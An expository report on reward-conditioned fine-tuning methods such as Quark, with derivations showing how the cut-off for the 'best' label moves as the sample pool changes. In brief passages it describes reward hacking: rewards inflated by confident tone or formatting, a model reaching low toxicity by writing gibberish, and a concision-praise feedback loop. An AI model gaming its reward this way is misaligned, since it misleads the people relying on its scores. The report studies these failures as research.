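# What conditioning on the top reward quantile means when the sample pool keeps shifting

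## Background on reward scores, conditioning and quantiles

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its initial training. A developer has the model write many texts, scores each one, labels it by how well it scored, and trains the model further on the labelled texts. Later, the developer puts the label for high scores in front of a prompt, and the model writes the kind of text that followed that label in training. In some versions, such as *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), the label records a text's rank in a stored pool of the model's own samples. The pool changes during training, so the set of texts that get the label for the highest rank changes too.

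### Language models and maximum likelihood

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns each possible reply y a probability p(y|x). Sampling from the model means drawing one reply at random according to these probabilities. There are too many possible replies to store a probability for each, so the model works through a reply in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a two-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.4.

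Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The base model, written p_0, is the model before fine-tuning. The usual training rule is maximum likelihood, which changes the model's parameters to make the training texts as probable as possible. Probabilities must sum to one, so the model cannot make everything likely, and the best it can do is match the frequencies in the data. If 90 of 100 training replies to a question are "yes" and 10 are "no", the ideal model answers "yes" 90% of the time. A model that always answers "yes" does worse on this measure, even if "yes" is the right answer, because maximum likelihood favors matching the proportions in the training set over picking the best reply.

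The standard measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over y of P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Take P as 90% "yes" and 10% "no", and Q as an even split. Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that the maximum-likelihood loss equals the KL divergence of the model from the data distribution plus a constant that training cannot affect. The loss is therefore smallest when the model reproduces the data distribution.

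### Measured reward and true quality

A reward model, in the broad sense used here, is any function that scores a text or an action. Many reward models come from human comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick one, and training fits a score r such that the probability of preferring the first reply is σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only the difference enters, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score of 3.2 from such a model means little until there are other scores to set beside it, which is one attraction of ranking. (The comparisons never cross from one prompt to another, either, so nothing in this training makes a 3.2 on one prompt equivalent to a 3.2 on the next.)

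Other reward models give scores that have units. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) scored each sentence as the negative of a classifier's probability that it was toxic. For Python code, it used a rule-based checker, and the score was the negative of the number of style violations per character.

The number that comes out is the measured reward. The thing it is meant to track is true quality, which training does not observe. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey how the two come apart. A score fitted to human preferences squeezes many criteria into one number, and a confident tone or tidy formatting may raise it. When an AI model does the judging, the score inherits that model's blind spots. A program that checks only final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess. *Theoretical Limits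 of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines the gap as a residual, measured minus true, which amounts to

measured reward = true quality + error.

When a method uses reward scores only to rank replies, errors in the scores matter only if they change the order. Adding five points to every reply's score does no harm, but a reply with true quality 60 and an error of +15 scores 75 and outranks a reply with true quality 70 and no error. Wang and colleagues likewise define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference.

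### Quantiles and bins

Quantiles are the cut points that divide a sorted collection into equally large groups. The median, for example, divides it into two. Dividing the scores 1 to 8 into four groups puts the cut points between 2 and 3, between 4 and 5, and between 6 and 7. Many papers also call the groups quantiles, but this report calls them bins and uses K for the number of bins. With K = 4, the third bin contains the scores 5 and 6, and the top bin contains 7 and 8. The cut-off is the lowest measured reward in the top bin, here 7.

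### Control tokens

A developer can get different behaviour out of one model by labelling its training texts. The label, called a control token, goes before the text and indicates some property of it. At sampling time, the developer chooses the label and the model continues from it. The training rule stays the same, since the label is more text for the model to condition on.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model this way, on 140 GB of text with codes that mostly named the source. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the code for horror stories and a satisfied customer's review under the code for product reviews. Reviews could also include a star rating, so a user could ask for a rating and get a matching review, which is close to conditioning on a score.

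Korbak and colleagues computed the label from a reward model. They gave a segment of text a "good" token if its reward reached a set level and a "bad" token if it did not, then sampled with the "good" token. The bad text stays in the training set, so the model can still learn from it, but nobody samples with the "bad" token. In their toxicity experiment, the model's output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training on the same data.

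In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge grade training documents on a five-step scale from "low" to "high" and put the grade, in words, before each document. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with grades on the mathematics and code portion of its data, the average score over a set of benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. In a related experiment, which continued the training of an existing model, the model did only about as well as one trained the ordinary way when the question had no label in front of it, so the gain came from including the label in the prompt. For small, heavily curated datasets, where the judge's grades bunched together, they instead compared documents in pairs, fitted a score to the outcomes and divided the scores into the same five labels. A "high" label from this procedure is therefore relative to the other documents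 in the set.

These methods build on control codes and on return-conditioned reinforcement learning, which includes upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer. In the latter approach, a program that acts step by step learns which actions went with which total reward and then receives a high total as its instruction.

### What the top label selects

Suppose training teaches the model to reproduce exactly the distribution of texts with each label. We call this idealisation exact fit. What does the model then write when the prompt comes with the label "top"?

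Let p(y|x) be the distribution that the training replies came from, which at the start is the base model's. Let P(top | x, y) be the probability that reply y gets the top label, and P(top | x) the share of all replies to x that get it. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, top) = p(y|x) · P(top | x, y) / P(top | x).

The denominator is the same for every reply, so the model samples replies in proportion to p(y|x), how often the data source produced the reply, times P(top | x, y), how often that reply earned the label. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression for actions and total rewards. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as an importance-weighted version of the policy (the rule for picking actions) that generated the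 data.

With a single, sharp cut-off, P(top | x, y) is either 1 or 0. Conditioning on the top label therefore removes replies below the cut-off and keeps the relative probabilities of those above it. If one top reply was three times as likely as another under p, it is still three times as likely, even when the rarer one has the higher score, because the label doesn't distinguish between replies in the top bin. A reply that p never produces stays at probability zero, however good it would have been.

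Conditioning on a noisy label can change a policy very little, because the label barely distinguishes better options from worse ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that picks between them evenly succeeds half the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of picking them to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the policy's success rate to 0.50005. Always choosing the better option would give 0.505, so conditioning achieves 1% of the possible improvement.

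The rule for whole replies also applies to a language model that writes one token at a time. Under exact fit, the model multiplies its old probability for each next token by the chance of ending up with the top label after adding the token, divided by that chance before adding it. Multiplying these ratios along the reply cancels the intermediate chances and leaves the formula above.

No real model fits exactly, but Russo bounds the resulting error. For text, if the model's loss on the top-labelled replies exceeds the minimum by Δ nats per reply, its chance of producing a top-labelled reply differs from the ideal by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 nats therefore changes that chance by at most ten percentage points. The bound is loose for long texts because Δ adds up over tokens. At 500 tokens, an excess of 0.004 nats per token adds up to 2 nats per reply, and the bound becomes 100 percentage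 points, which is no constraint.

Both factors in the formula come from outside the label. One depends on which samples were in the data, and the other depends on the cutoff chosen for "top".

### Ten replies, then twenty

Suppose a model writes ten different replies to one prompt, and a reward model scores each out of 100. The developer ranks the replies by score and divides them into K = 5 bins of two, labeling the top bin "best". After some training, the same model writes ten more replies, all scoring higher than any of the first ten. The developer adds them to the pool and ranks all twenty again, which puts four replies in each bin.

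| Bin | First ranking | Second ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ("best") | 66, 71 | 88, 90, 93, 96 |
| 4 | 52, 57 | 78, 80, 83, 85 |
| 3 | 38, 44 | 66, 71, 73, 75 |
| 2 | 25, 31 | 38, 44, 52, 57 |
| 1 | 12, 19 | 12, 19, 25, 31 |

The replies that scored 66 and 71 used to be in the "best" bin and are now in the middle one. Their wording and scores are the same, but the cut-off for "best" has risen from 66 to 88 because the other replies in the pool have changed.

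Suppose the replies within each pool are equally frequent. A model that fits the first ranking exactly, when asked for "best", returns the replies that scored 66 and 71 half the time each, for an average of 68.5. The KL divergence of this distribution from a uniform distribution over the ten replies is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. A model that fits the second ranking exactly averages 91.75 on the same request and never returns the reply that scored 71.

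The label can also become easier to earn. If the second ten replies had all scored below 12, the top bin would have held 52, 57, 66 and 71, and the replies scoring 52 and 57 would have gained the label without improving. A label that depends on a text's rank in the pool is a relative label. The alternative is a fixed threshold, a level of measured reward that stays the same whatever the pool contains. With a threshold of 66, the original two replies would have kept their label in the larger pool, and the ten replies actually added would all have earned it too.

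In the training data, "best" meant only that one reward model had scored a reply in the top fifth of its pool, and in the example the pool changed from one ranking to the next. A developer who puts "best" in front of a prompt presumably wants a good reply, but it is unclear what the word means in that prompt.

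## The training loop that ranks its own samples

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, keeps re-ranking samples throughout training, much as in the twenty-reply example. Lu and colleagues built it to remove unwanted behaviors, such as toxic or repetitive writing, from a pretrained model. Later methods keep most of the loop but change the labels, the rewards or the source of the first samples.

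### One round, step by step

The developer starts with two copies of the base model. One stays fixed as p_0, and training changes the other, written p_θ. The base model writes a reply to each training prompt, the reward model scores the replies, and the developer stores every prompt, reply and score in the pool. A round then has three steps:

1. Sort the whole pool by measured reward and cut it into K equally large bins. Each bin has its own token, from r_1 for the lowest to r_K for the highest.
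2. Pick a bin at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a text from it. Put the bin's token in front of the prompt and update p_θ to make the reply more probable. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
3. Put r_K in front of the training prompts, have p_θ write new replies, score them and add them to the pool.

The next round sorts the pool again, ranking old texts alongside new ones because nothing is removed. The reward tokens are new entries in the model's vocabulary with no prior meaning, so the model learns what r_K stands for from the texts that follow it. After the last round, r_K also goes in front of a user's prompt.

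Because the bins are equally large, picking a bin first and then a text from it gives every text in the pool the same chance of being picked. With K = 5, a fifth of the training texts therefore carry the top label, however good or bad the pool is. A fixed threshold would not guarantee this, and a weak model might produce almost nothing that passes it.

The sort runs across all prompts at once, which matters when some prompts are easier than others. Suppose the cut-off for the top bin is 0.85, every reply to a gardening question scores above 0.9, and no reply to an insult scores above 0.6. The top bin then contains replies to the gardening question but none to the insult. The exact-fit formula is undefined for the insult because P(top | x) is zero, so when the model gets the insult with r_K, its reply depends on how it generalises from other prompts. The problem is worse when the scores come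 from human comparisons, since people only compared replies to the same prompt. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues met this problem when they applied Quark to summarization in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024). They switched to ranking each prompt's samples separately and reported that the change was crucial for training, though they gave no figures for the version without it.

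### The objective

In the second step, training maximizes the average, over bins k drawn with equal probability and over texts (x, y) drawn from bin k, of

log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β · sum over t of KL( p_0(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y_<t, r_k) ),

where y_<t stands for the tokens of the reply before position t.

The first term is maximum likelihood with the label as part of the input. On its own, it pulls the model towards the distribution of texts in each bin. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base model. At every position in the reply, it compares the base model's probabilities for the next token, computed without a label, with the trained model's probabilities given the label. The weight β sets how much this counts. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 0.37 nats, as between a 90–10 split and an even one, costs about 0.018. The penalty reaches zero only if the model ignores the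 labels and behaves like p_0 under all of them, so the two terms always pull against each other. (The sample code for this loss passes the two distributions to the KL function in the opposite order, which gives KL(p_θ‖p_0) instead.)

The measured reward doesn't appear in the formula and affects training only through the sort. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the main reinforcement learning method Lu and colleagues compared against, uses the size of the reward. The further a reply scores above the expected reward, the more PPO raises its probability. A second trained network usually predicts the expected reward. PPO also reduces the reward itself by the penalty for moving away from the base model.

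### Removing toxicity from GPT-2

The best-known experiment used GPT-2 large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, as its base model. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 openings that tend to lead language models to write toxic continuations. Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 of them, with K = 5 and β = 0.05. Their reward model was the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is, with scores scaled from 0 for toxic to 1 for non-toxic. They trained for 8,000 updates of 128 texts each and drew a fresh batch of samples about every 500 updates.

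They then sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 nontoxic test prompts. "Toxic probability" below is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 counted as toxic. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to predict. It is a rough gauge of fluency, and lower values are better. Dist-2 and dist-3 measure diversity by counting distinct two-word and three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

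| Model | Toxic probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | dist-2 | dist-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.218 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.196 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Quark removed most of the measured toxicity and only slightly reduced fluency and diversity. Earlier methods that steered GPT-2 during generation produced far less fluent text. DExperts, for example, reached a toxic probability of 0.128 at a perplexity of 32.41. On prompts from a separate collection of short-story openings, Quark lowered the toxic probability from 0.610 to 0.018, compared with 0.048 for PPO.

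The lead over PPO is about 90 prompts in 10,000, which is more than chance in the selection of test prompts would usually produce. But two training runs of the same method can also differ, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing budget to run enough random seeds to put error bars on any of their results.

The human ratings matter more here because the same API supplied both the reward and the test score. Three raters compared each pair of continuations, for 100 prompts from each source. They judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, with no winner in the rest. They also rated it more fluent than PPO's by 28% to 18% and more on topic by 22% to 14%. But Quark and PPO tied on toxicity at 12% each for the RealToxicityPrompts openings, although the paper describes Quark as less toxic than every rival. Quark also tied at 12%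 each with DAPT, which is GPT-2 after further training on non-toxic text, even though DAPT's toxic probability under the API was 0.360, ten times Quark's.

Part of this mismatch comes from the design of the two tests. The toxic probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw only two per prompt from each model and would have missed most rare failures. Raters did find Quark less toxic than PPO on the story openings, by 15% to 8%. The human ratings are enough to conclude that Quark's text was less toxic than GPT-2's, but they don't establish whether Quark beat PPO at the task.

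The loop also worked with other rewards. With a sentiment classifier as the reward model, the share of positive continuations of negative prompts rose from 0 to 46.55%, compared with 43.13% for PPO. To reduce repetition, Lu and colleagues used a smaller GPT-2 with K = 8 and rewarded replies for not repeating word sequences. Raters' overall score rose from 1.96 to 2.77 out of 5. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, scored 3.00 alone and 3.87 combined with Quark. When an unwanted property is simple enough to write into the loss, ranking whole texts is evidently not the best way to remove it, but it can still help when combined with that loss.

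### Which parts of the loop matter

Lu and colleagues changed parts of the method and repeated the toxicity experiment, this time on validation prompts. The first row of the table is for the standard method.

| How the model sampled new texts | Bins in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | dist-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the top label | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| With a random label | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
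| From p_0, with no label | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| With the top label | Top only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| With no label | Top only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

Sampling new texts with the top label made a large difference to toxicity. When all new texts came from p_0 instead, the pool grew but its quality stayed the same, and the toxic probability ended at 0.183 rather than 0.035. Conditioning on the top fifth of the base model's own writing was therefore not enough, and much of the remaining improvement came from adding the model's better samples to the pool. Random labels did barely better than p_0 on average maximum toxicity, presumably because only a fifth of those samples were generated with the top label.

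With the number of updates held fixed, sampling more often lowered toxicity and made the text more diverse, while perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suspect that the larger pool at first protected the model from overfitting, and that lowering toxicity later began to make the text less fluent.

Increasing the number of bins, K, made the top bin more selective. It holds the best 20% of the pool at K = 5 and the best 10% at K = 10. As K rose, toxicity fell and the text moved slightly further from the base model's. K therefore sets what share of a pool counts as "best", regardless of how good the pool is.

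Training on the top bin alone gave the lowest toxicity, with a toxic probability of 0.014. It also damaged the writing, raising perplexity from 12.72 to 21.92 and lowering dist-2 from 0.79 to 0.43. A model that reproduced each bin perfectly would write the same text under r_K whether or not it had also trained on the other four bins, so the damage must come from imperfect fit. Lu and colleagues suggest overfitting, which is consistent with the fact that, with the same number of updates and a fifth of the texts, the model sees each top text five times as often. If so, the bad texts help the model keep producing ordinary, varied English, while the label keeps their faults out of the output.

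The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. Both runs trained only on the top bin, but one had the token r_K in front of every training text. A constant token carries no information, so under exact fit the two runs should match. Instead, the run without the token was more than twice as toxic and much more fluent. The paper reports this as evidence that control tokens are useful, but doesn't explain why a constant one would be.

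Removing the KL penalty, by contrast, changed little. The toxic probability was 0.031 without it and 0.035 with it, and perplexity was 13.29 without it and 12.72 with it. Dropping the lower four bins harmed fluency far more than removing the penalty, which is meant to preserve fluency. However, Abadal Lloret and colleagues found that without the penalty, their model reached low toxicity by writing gibberish, although they used the same task, base model and values of K and β. This may be because they had added a loss term that rewards spreading probability over many tokens, which could push a model towards random text when there is no penalty.

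Lu and colleagues also tracked the text that the model wrote under each label during training. At any one time, a higher label gave less toxic text, but toxicity also fell steadily under all five labels, including the lowest. Relative labels would produce this pattern, since cleaner samples entering the pool raise the standard of every bin, but a general shift toward milder text regardless of label would look much the same. Lu and colleagues propose deleting the tokens for toxic bins before a public release so that users can't ask for them, and note that this would lower the rate of bad behaviour without ruling it out.

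None of these experiments isolates the effect of moving the bins, so they don't show how much of Quark's improvement depends on it. The run that sampled only from p_0 comes closest, because repeated draws from one fixed model leave the cut-offs nearly unchanged, but it also removed the improved samples. A clean test would keep sampling with the top label and compare re-ranking every round with keeping the first round's cut-offs. With fixed cut-offs, the top label would keep a stable meaning, but more samples would qualify for it as the model improved, and it would stop separating good samples from better ones.

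### More than one reward

Quark ranks texts on a single number, which is awkward when a text has to be good in several ways. *STEER* (Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the loop to rewriting text in any of eleven styles, from Shakespeare to Twitter. Automatic scores between 0 and 1 measured how well each rewrite matched the style, how fluent it was and how well it kept the meaning, and the product of the three was the combined score. One version used a single token to record the rank of the product, while another used three tokens to record the rank of each score separately. After 15,000 training steps, the average combined score, out of 100, was 27.4 with three tokens and 19.9 with one, and each component score was also higher with three.

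They credit the extra detail in the labels. The explanation could also be that three top labels together are a stricter condition. If the three scores were independent and K were 5, only one text in 125 would be in the top bin on all three, compared with one in five for the product. Comparing three tokens with a single token that has many more bins would help separate the two explanations.

STEER also needed a different starting pool. Ranking always produces a top fifth, even when all the samples are useless, and the available base model was a paraphraser that flattened style instead of adding it. Hallinan and colleagues therefore generated candidate rewrites by combining the paraphraser with models trained on each style, and kept the best 200,000 per target style, about 2.2 million in all. The model trained on this ranked collection before it began adding its own samples. The final system,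 with 775 million parameters, averaged 34.3 on the combined score, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and ten examples in its prompt, averaged 14.7. This comparison favours STEER because its training optimised the same score. In a human evaluation of 330 rewrites, GPT-3 was clearly better at preserving meaning, and STEER scored higher overall because of its much higher automatic score for style.

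*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) also gives each reward its own set of tokens. Its method, MaRio, trains a 0.7-billion-parameter model to explain its reasoning before answering a question. The model first trained on explanations from a larger model, which were also added to the sample pool. The rewards covered plausibility, consistency with the correct answer, lack of repetition and whether the final answer was right. One variant used all the reward tokens from the start, and another introduced them in stages. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several reasoning steps, accuracy was 57.64% after ordinary fine-tuning, 60.26% with all reward tokens at once and 65.07% with staged tokens. On three other datasets with published figures, using all the tokens at once did slightly better than staging them. Across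 five datasets, annotators preferred only MaRio's explanation in 67% to 83% of comparisons with a model that had never trained on these rewards. These results support the method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of ranking.

MaRio's reward for a right answer can only be 0 or 1, and such scores don't divide neatly into equal bins. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) used Quark with one bin each for the reward values 1, 0 and −1. When each possible score has its own label, a sample's label no longer depends on the rest of the pool.

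### Words in place of tokens

Abadal Lloret and colleagues kept the ranking but replaced the meaningless tokens with phrases in ordinary language, which the model had already been trained on. In their toxicity experiment, the five bins became "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". Each phrase still labelled a fifth of the pool, even though it sounds like an absolute description, so a text in the bottom fifth got "very toxic" however mild it was. The resulting model had a toxic probability of 0.004, compared with 0.018 for the original Quark model.

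The original paper reported the second figure as 0.035. The model had not changed, but the Perspective API had, and the newer version rated the model's output as less toxic. This also complicates the comparison, because Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained and tested on the 2023 version, while the Quark model had trained on the 2022 one. Their loss also had the additional term mentioned above. Some of the gain may come from these differences rather than from the use of words.

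Their summarization experiment is fairer, since they trained both versions themselves, using the same reward model and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each prompt, they sampled 96 summaries, ranked them, split the ranking into five bins, and trained on two summaries from each bin. The word-labelled model earned an average reward of 3.58, and Quark, which uses tokens, earned 3.52. Both beat a PPO model, which earned 3.38, with about a sixth of its training prompts. But when GPT-4 judged the summaries, it preferred the word-labelled model's to PPO's half the time and Quark's to PPO's only 36% of the time, even though Quark's average reward was higher than PPO's. GPT-4's judgments are an imperfect measure too, because it is known to favor length and PPO's summaries were the longest of the three.

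When the labels were longer, free-form comments that GPT-3.5 wrote on each summary, the reward fell slightly, from the starting model's 2.89 to 2.82 after six rounds. Abadal Lloret and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, and they suspect that this left the trained model with little to learn from.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, had more success with a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, and comments from GPT-5-nano. The model first trained on its own answers to mathematics problems, each preceded by the comment it had received. It then generated new answers with a favourable comment in the prompt, received a fresh comment on each and trained on the new pairs. The method does not rank answers, and each round trains only on that round's samples, so new answers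 are not measured against old ones.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 27.0% for the base model, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the loop. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same problem, reached 38.4%. As in the Quark experiments, labelling the base model's own samples was only a first step. Sampling again under the good label produced 9.9 of the 11.7 percentage points gained here. The model also learned to respond differently to the labels. After the first stage, it solved 68.5% of one benchmark's problems when given a favourable comment first and 17.1% when given a damning one, compared with 63.8% for the base model.

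More recent work has moved further from ranking. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model over a grid of risk levels that the developer picks in advance, and the user selects a level when sampling. Like Quark, it steers one model with a condition in the input, but the condition is a setting rather than a grade assigned to a text.

A label's meaning can still shift after the pool is dropped. Many of GPT-5-nano's favourable comments praised answers for being concise, and when Luo and colleagues included those comments in the requests they sampled with, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a request for a concise answer produced a short one, the short answer earned praise for concision, and training on that pair made the next answer shorter still. When they removed comments about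 length from the requests, answers instead grew longer as training went on.

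## How the cut-off for "best" moves between rounds

None of the Quark experiments isolates the moving cut-off, but we can calculate how far it moves in a simple setting. Suppose there is a single prompt and a continuous reward, so that no two replies tie. Each round adds the same large number of samples, training has no KL penalty, and the model fits every bin exactly. Let t be the number of rounds of new samples, with t = 0 for the initial pool from the base model. Let c_t be the cut-off after round t, and let the tail share q_t be the fraction of the base model's samples that would reach it.

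The tail share q_t measures how strict "best" is, independent of the reward's units. If q_t is 0.01, one in a hundred samples from the base model would earn the top label. In the initial pool, q_0 = 1/K for any reward model. How q_t changes after that depends on whether the old samples stay in the pool.

### Replacing the pool each round

Suppose the developer discards the old samples whenever new ones arrive. After training on the initial pool, the model responds to r_K with texts that score at least c_0, and it writes each with probability p_0(y)/q_0. These texts make up the next pool, and the new cut-off c_1 selects the best 1/K of them. A share q_1 of the base model's samples reaches c_1. Among the new samples, the share that reaches c_1 is q_1/q_0, because the texts below c_0 are gone. Setting q_1/q_0 equal to 1/K, with q_0 = 1/K, gives q_1 = 1/K².

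Training on the new top bin gives each text above c_1 the probability p_0(y)/q_1 and every other text zero. The old cut-off has dropped out of the formula, since any text that clears c_1 also clears c_0. Conditioning twice on a relative label therefore has the same result as conditioning the base model once on a higher fixed threshold. The argument repeats in every round, so

q_t = K^−(t+1).

With K = 5, the top label covers the best 1 in 5 base samples in the first round, then the best 1 in 25, 1 in 125 and 1 in 625 in the next three rounds.

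Every text above the cut-off is 1/q_t times as probable as it was under the base model p_0, so the KL divergence of the trained model from p_0 is ln(1/q_t), or (t+1) · ln K. Each round adds ln K nats, which is 1.61 for K = 5, regardless of how much the round raised the scores.

Statisticians use the same identity to estimate very small probabilities. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) analyses a method for events that direct simulation would almost never produce. The method sets a level at a quantile of the current sample's scores, keeps the points above it, copies and randomly perturbs them to refill the sample, and then sets the next level. Multiplying the surviving shares gives the probability of the rare event. At K = 5, reaching a one-in-625 event takes only four levels, and no single batch has to be large enough to contain such an event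 by luck. Fine-tuning has no such perturbation step, so the trained model itself has to produce new texts that score above the cut-off. If it only memorised the old ones, the cut-off would stop rising.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for methods that learn from human feedback, includes a modified version of Quark. Because sorting a growing pool slowed training, this version empties the pool whenever new samples arrive. It also trains only on the top bin. The run had 390 rounds of 512 samples each. Under exact fit, even with just two bins, that many rounds would bring the tail share down to about 10^−118. The real run can't have come anywhere near that figure, because it had a KL penalty and made only two passes over each batch. The recursion is best read as an upper bound on how fast the tail share can shrink.

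### Keeping every sample

The original Quark never empties its pool, so base-model texts are still ranked alongside all later samples. To find the cut-off, we can convert each sample into an equivalent number of base-model samples. A text that the model wrote under the cut-off c_(s−1) counts as 1/q_(s−1) base-model samples, because the base model would need that many tries, on average, to produce a text that reaches c_(s−1).

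After t rounds of new samples, the pool holds t + 1 equally large batches, and its top bin is (t+1)/K of a batch. That bin looks just like the best (t+1)/K of a batch picked out of 1 + 1/q_0 + … + 1/q_(t−1) batches of base samples. Hence

q_t = ((t+1)/K) / (1 + 1/q_0 + … + 1/q_(t−1)).

Suppose there are K = 5 equal bins, so the top bin initially holds the best one in 5 base samples. The first batch of new samples is worth five batches of base samples, which brings the pool's total to six with the initial batch. The pool now contains two batches, so its top bin is two fifths of a batch, and the cut-off moves to the best 0.4/6, or one in 15, of base samples. The next batch is therefore worth 15 base batches, for a total of 21. The top bin is now three fifths of a batch, and the cut-off moves to the best 0.6/21, or one in 35.

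The sum can be eliminated. The same equation for the previous round gives 1 + 1/q_0 + … + 1/q_(t−2) = t/(K · q_(t−1)). Adding 1/q_(t−1) turns the right-hand side into (t+K)/(K · q_(t−1)), and substituting this into the formula for q_t leaves

q_t = q_(t−1) · (t+1)/(t+K).

The factor is below one whenever K is at least 2, so under exact fit the cut-off only rises. It can fall only when the new samples fall short of the reward level the label represents, as in the variant of the twenty-reply example with worse new replies.

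For K = 5, multiplying the factors gives q_t = 24/((t+2)(t+3)(t+4)(t+5)). The tail share falls roughly like 1/t⁴, and for general K like 1/t^(K−1). This decay is polynomial, whereas the decay with a replaced pool is exponential. The table below also lists the cut-offs when the base model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

| Rounds of new samples | Tail share, pool replaced | Cut-off, pool replaced | Tail share, pool kept | Cut-off, pool kept |
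| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 0.067 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 2.41 | 0.029 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 2.95 | 0.014 | 2.19 |

After three rounds, the model is 6.4 nats from p_0 if the pool was replaced and 4.2 if it was kept. The difference keeps growing, and after fifteen rounds, about as many as in Quark's toxicity experiment, the distances would be 25.8 and 8.5 nats. These correspond to tail shares of one base sample in 153 billion and one in 4,845.

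Janson (2018), in *The hiring problem with rank-based strategies*, studies a problem with the same structure. A company interviews candidates one at a time and hires a candidate only if she beats a given rank among the people already hired. The candidates correspond to base samples, since they all come from one distribution, and the hired staff correspond to the pool. If a candidate must rank in the top 1/K of the staff, Janson's limit theorem implies that the chance of hiring the next candidate falls like m^−(K−1), where m is the number of people hired so far. This matches the recursion, except that Janson's theorem includes a random constant factor, which depends largely on the values of the first few candidates. A small initial pool with a few lucky samples could therefore hold the cut-off above the predicted curve for the rest of training. With tens of thousands of initial samples, these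 chance differences average out.

The two kinds of pool also differ in how often a request for "best" produces a text labelled "best". When the pool is replaced, exactly 1/K of the new samples get the top label in every round. When it is kept, the share is (t+1)/(t+K), which for K = 5 is a third in the first round, a half in the third and 80% in the fifteenth. A developer tracking this rate would see steady progress with the kept pool and none with the replaced one, although the samples improve faster in the replaced pool. Much of the apparent progress in the kept pool comes from old base-model texts filling the lower bins.

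A pool can also drop old samples gradually. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) trained a model to write protein sequences and ranked each new sequence against the 4,000 most recent rewards. They used the rank to weight the training updates, but a method with labels could keep the same kind of buffer. For K = 5 and a buffer of the last two rounds, the exact-fit tail share eventually shrinks to 31% of its previous value each round. The figure is 46% for a buffer of the last four rounds and 20% for full replacement. The decline is exponential in all three cases, and slows to a polynomial only if the pool never drops anything.

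### One text under several labels

In a pool that keeps every sample, with K = 5 and normally distributed rewards, a base-model text with a reward of 1.0 starts in the top bin because 16% of the initial texts score higher. After one round of new samples, 48% score higher and the text falls to the middle bin. After two rounds, 65% score higher and it is in the fourth bin from the top. By the fifth round, it is in the bottom bin. The table shows the reward at which each label begins.

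| Rounds of new samples | r_2 from | r_3 from | r_4 from | r_5 from | Label of the text scoring 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.84 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.84 | r_5 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.50 | r_3 |
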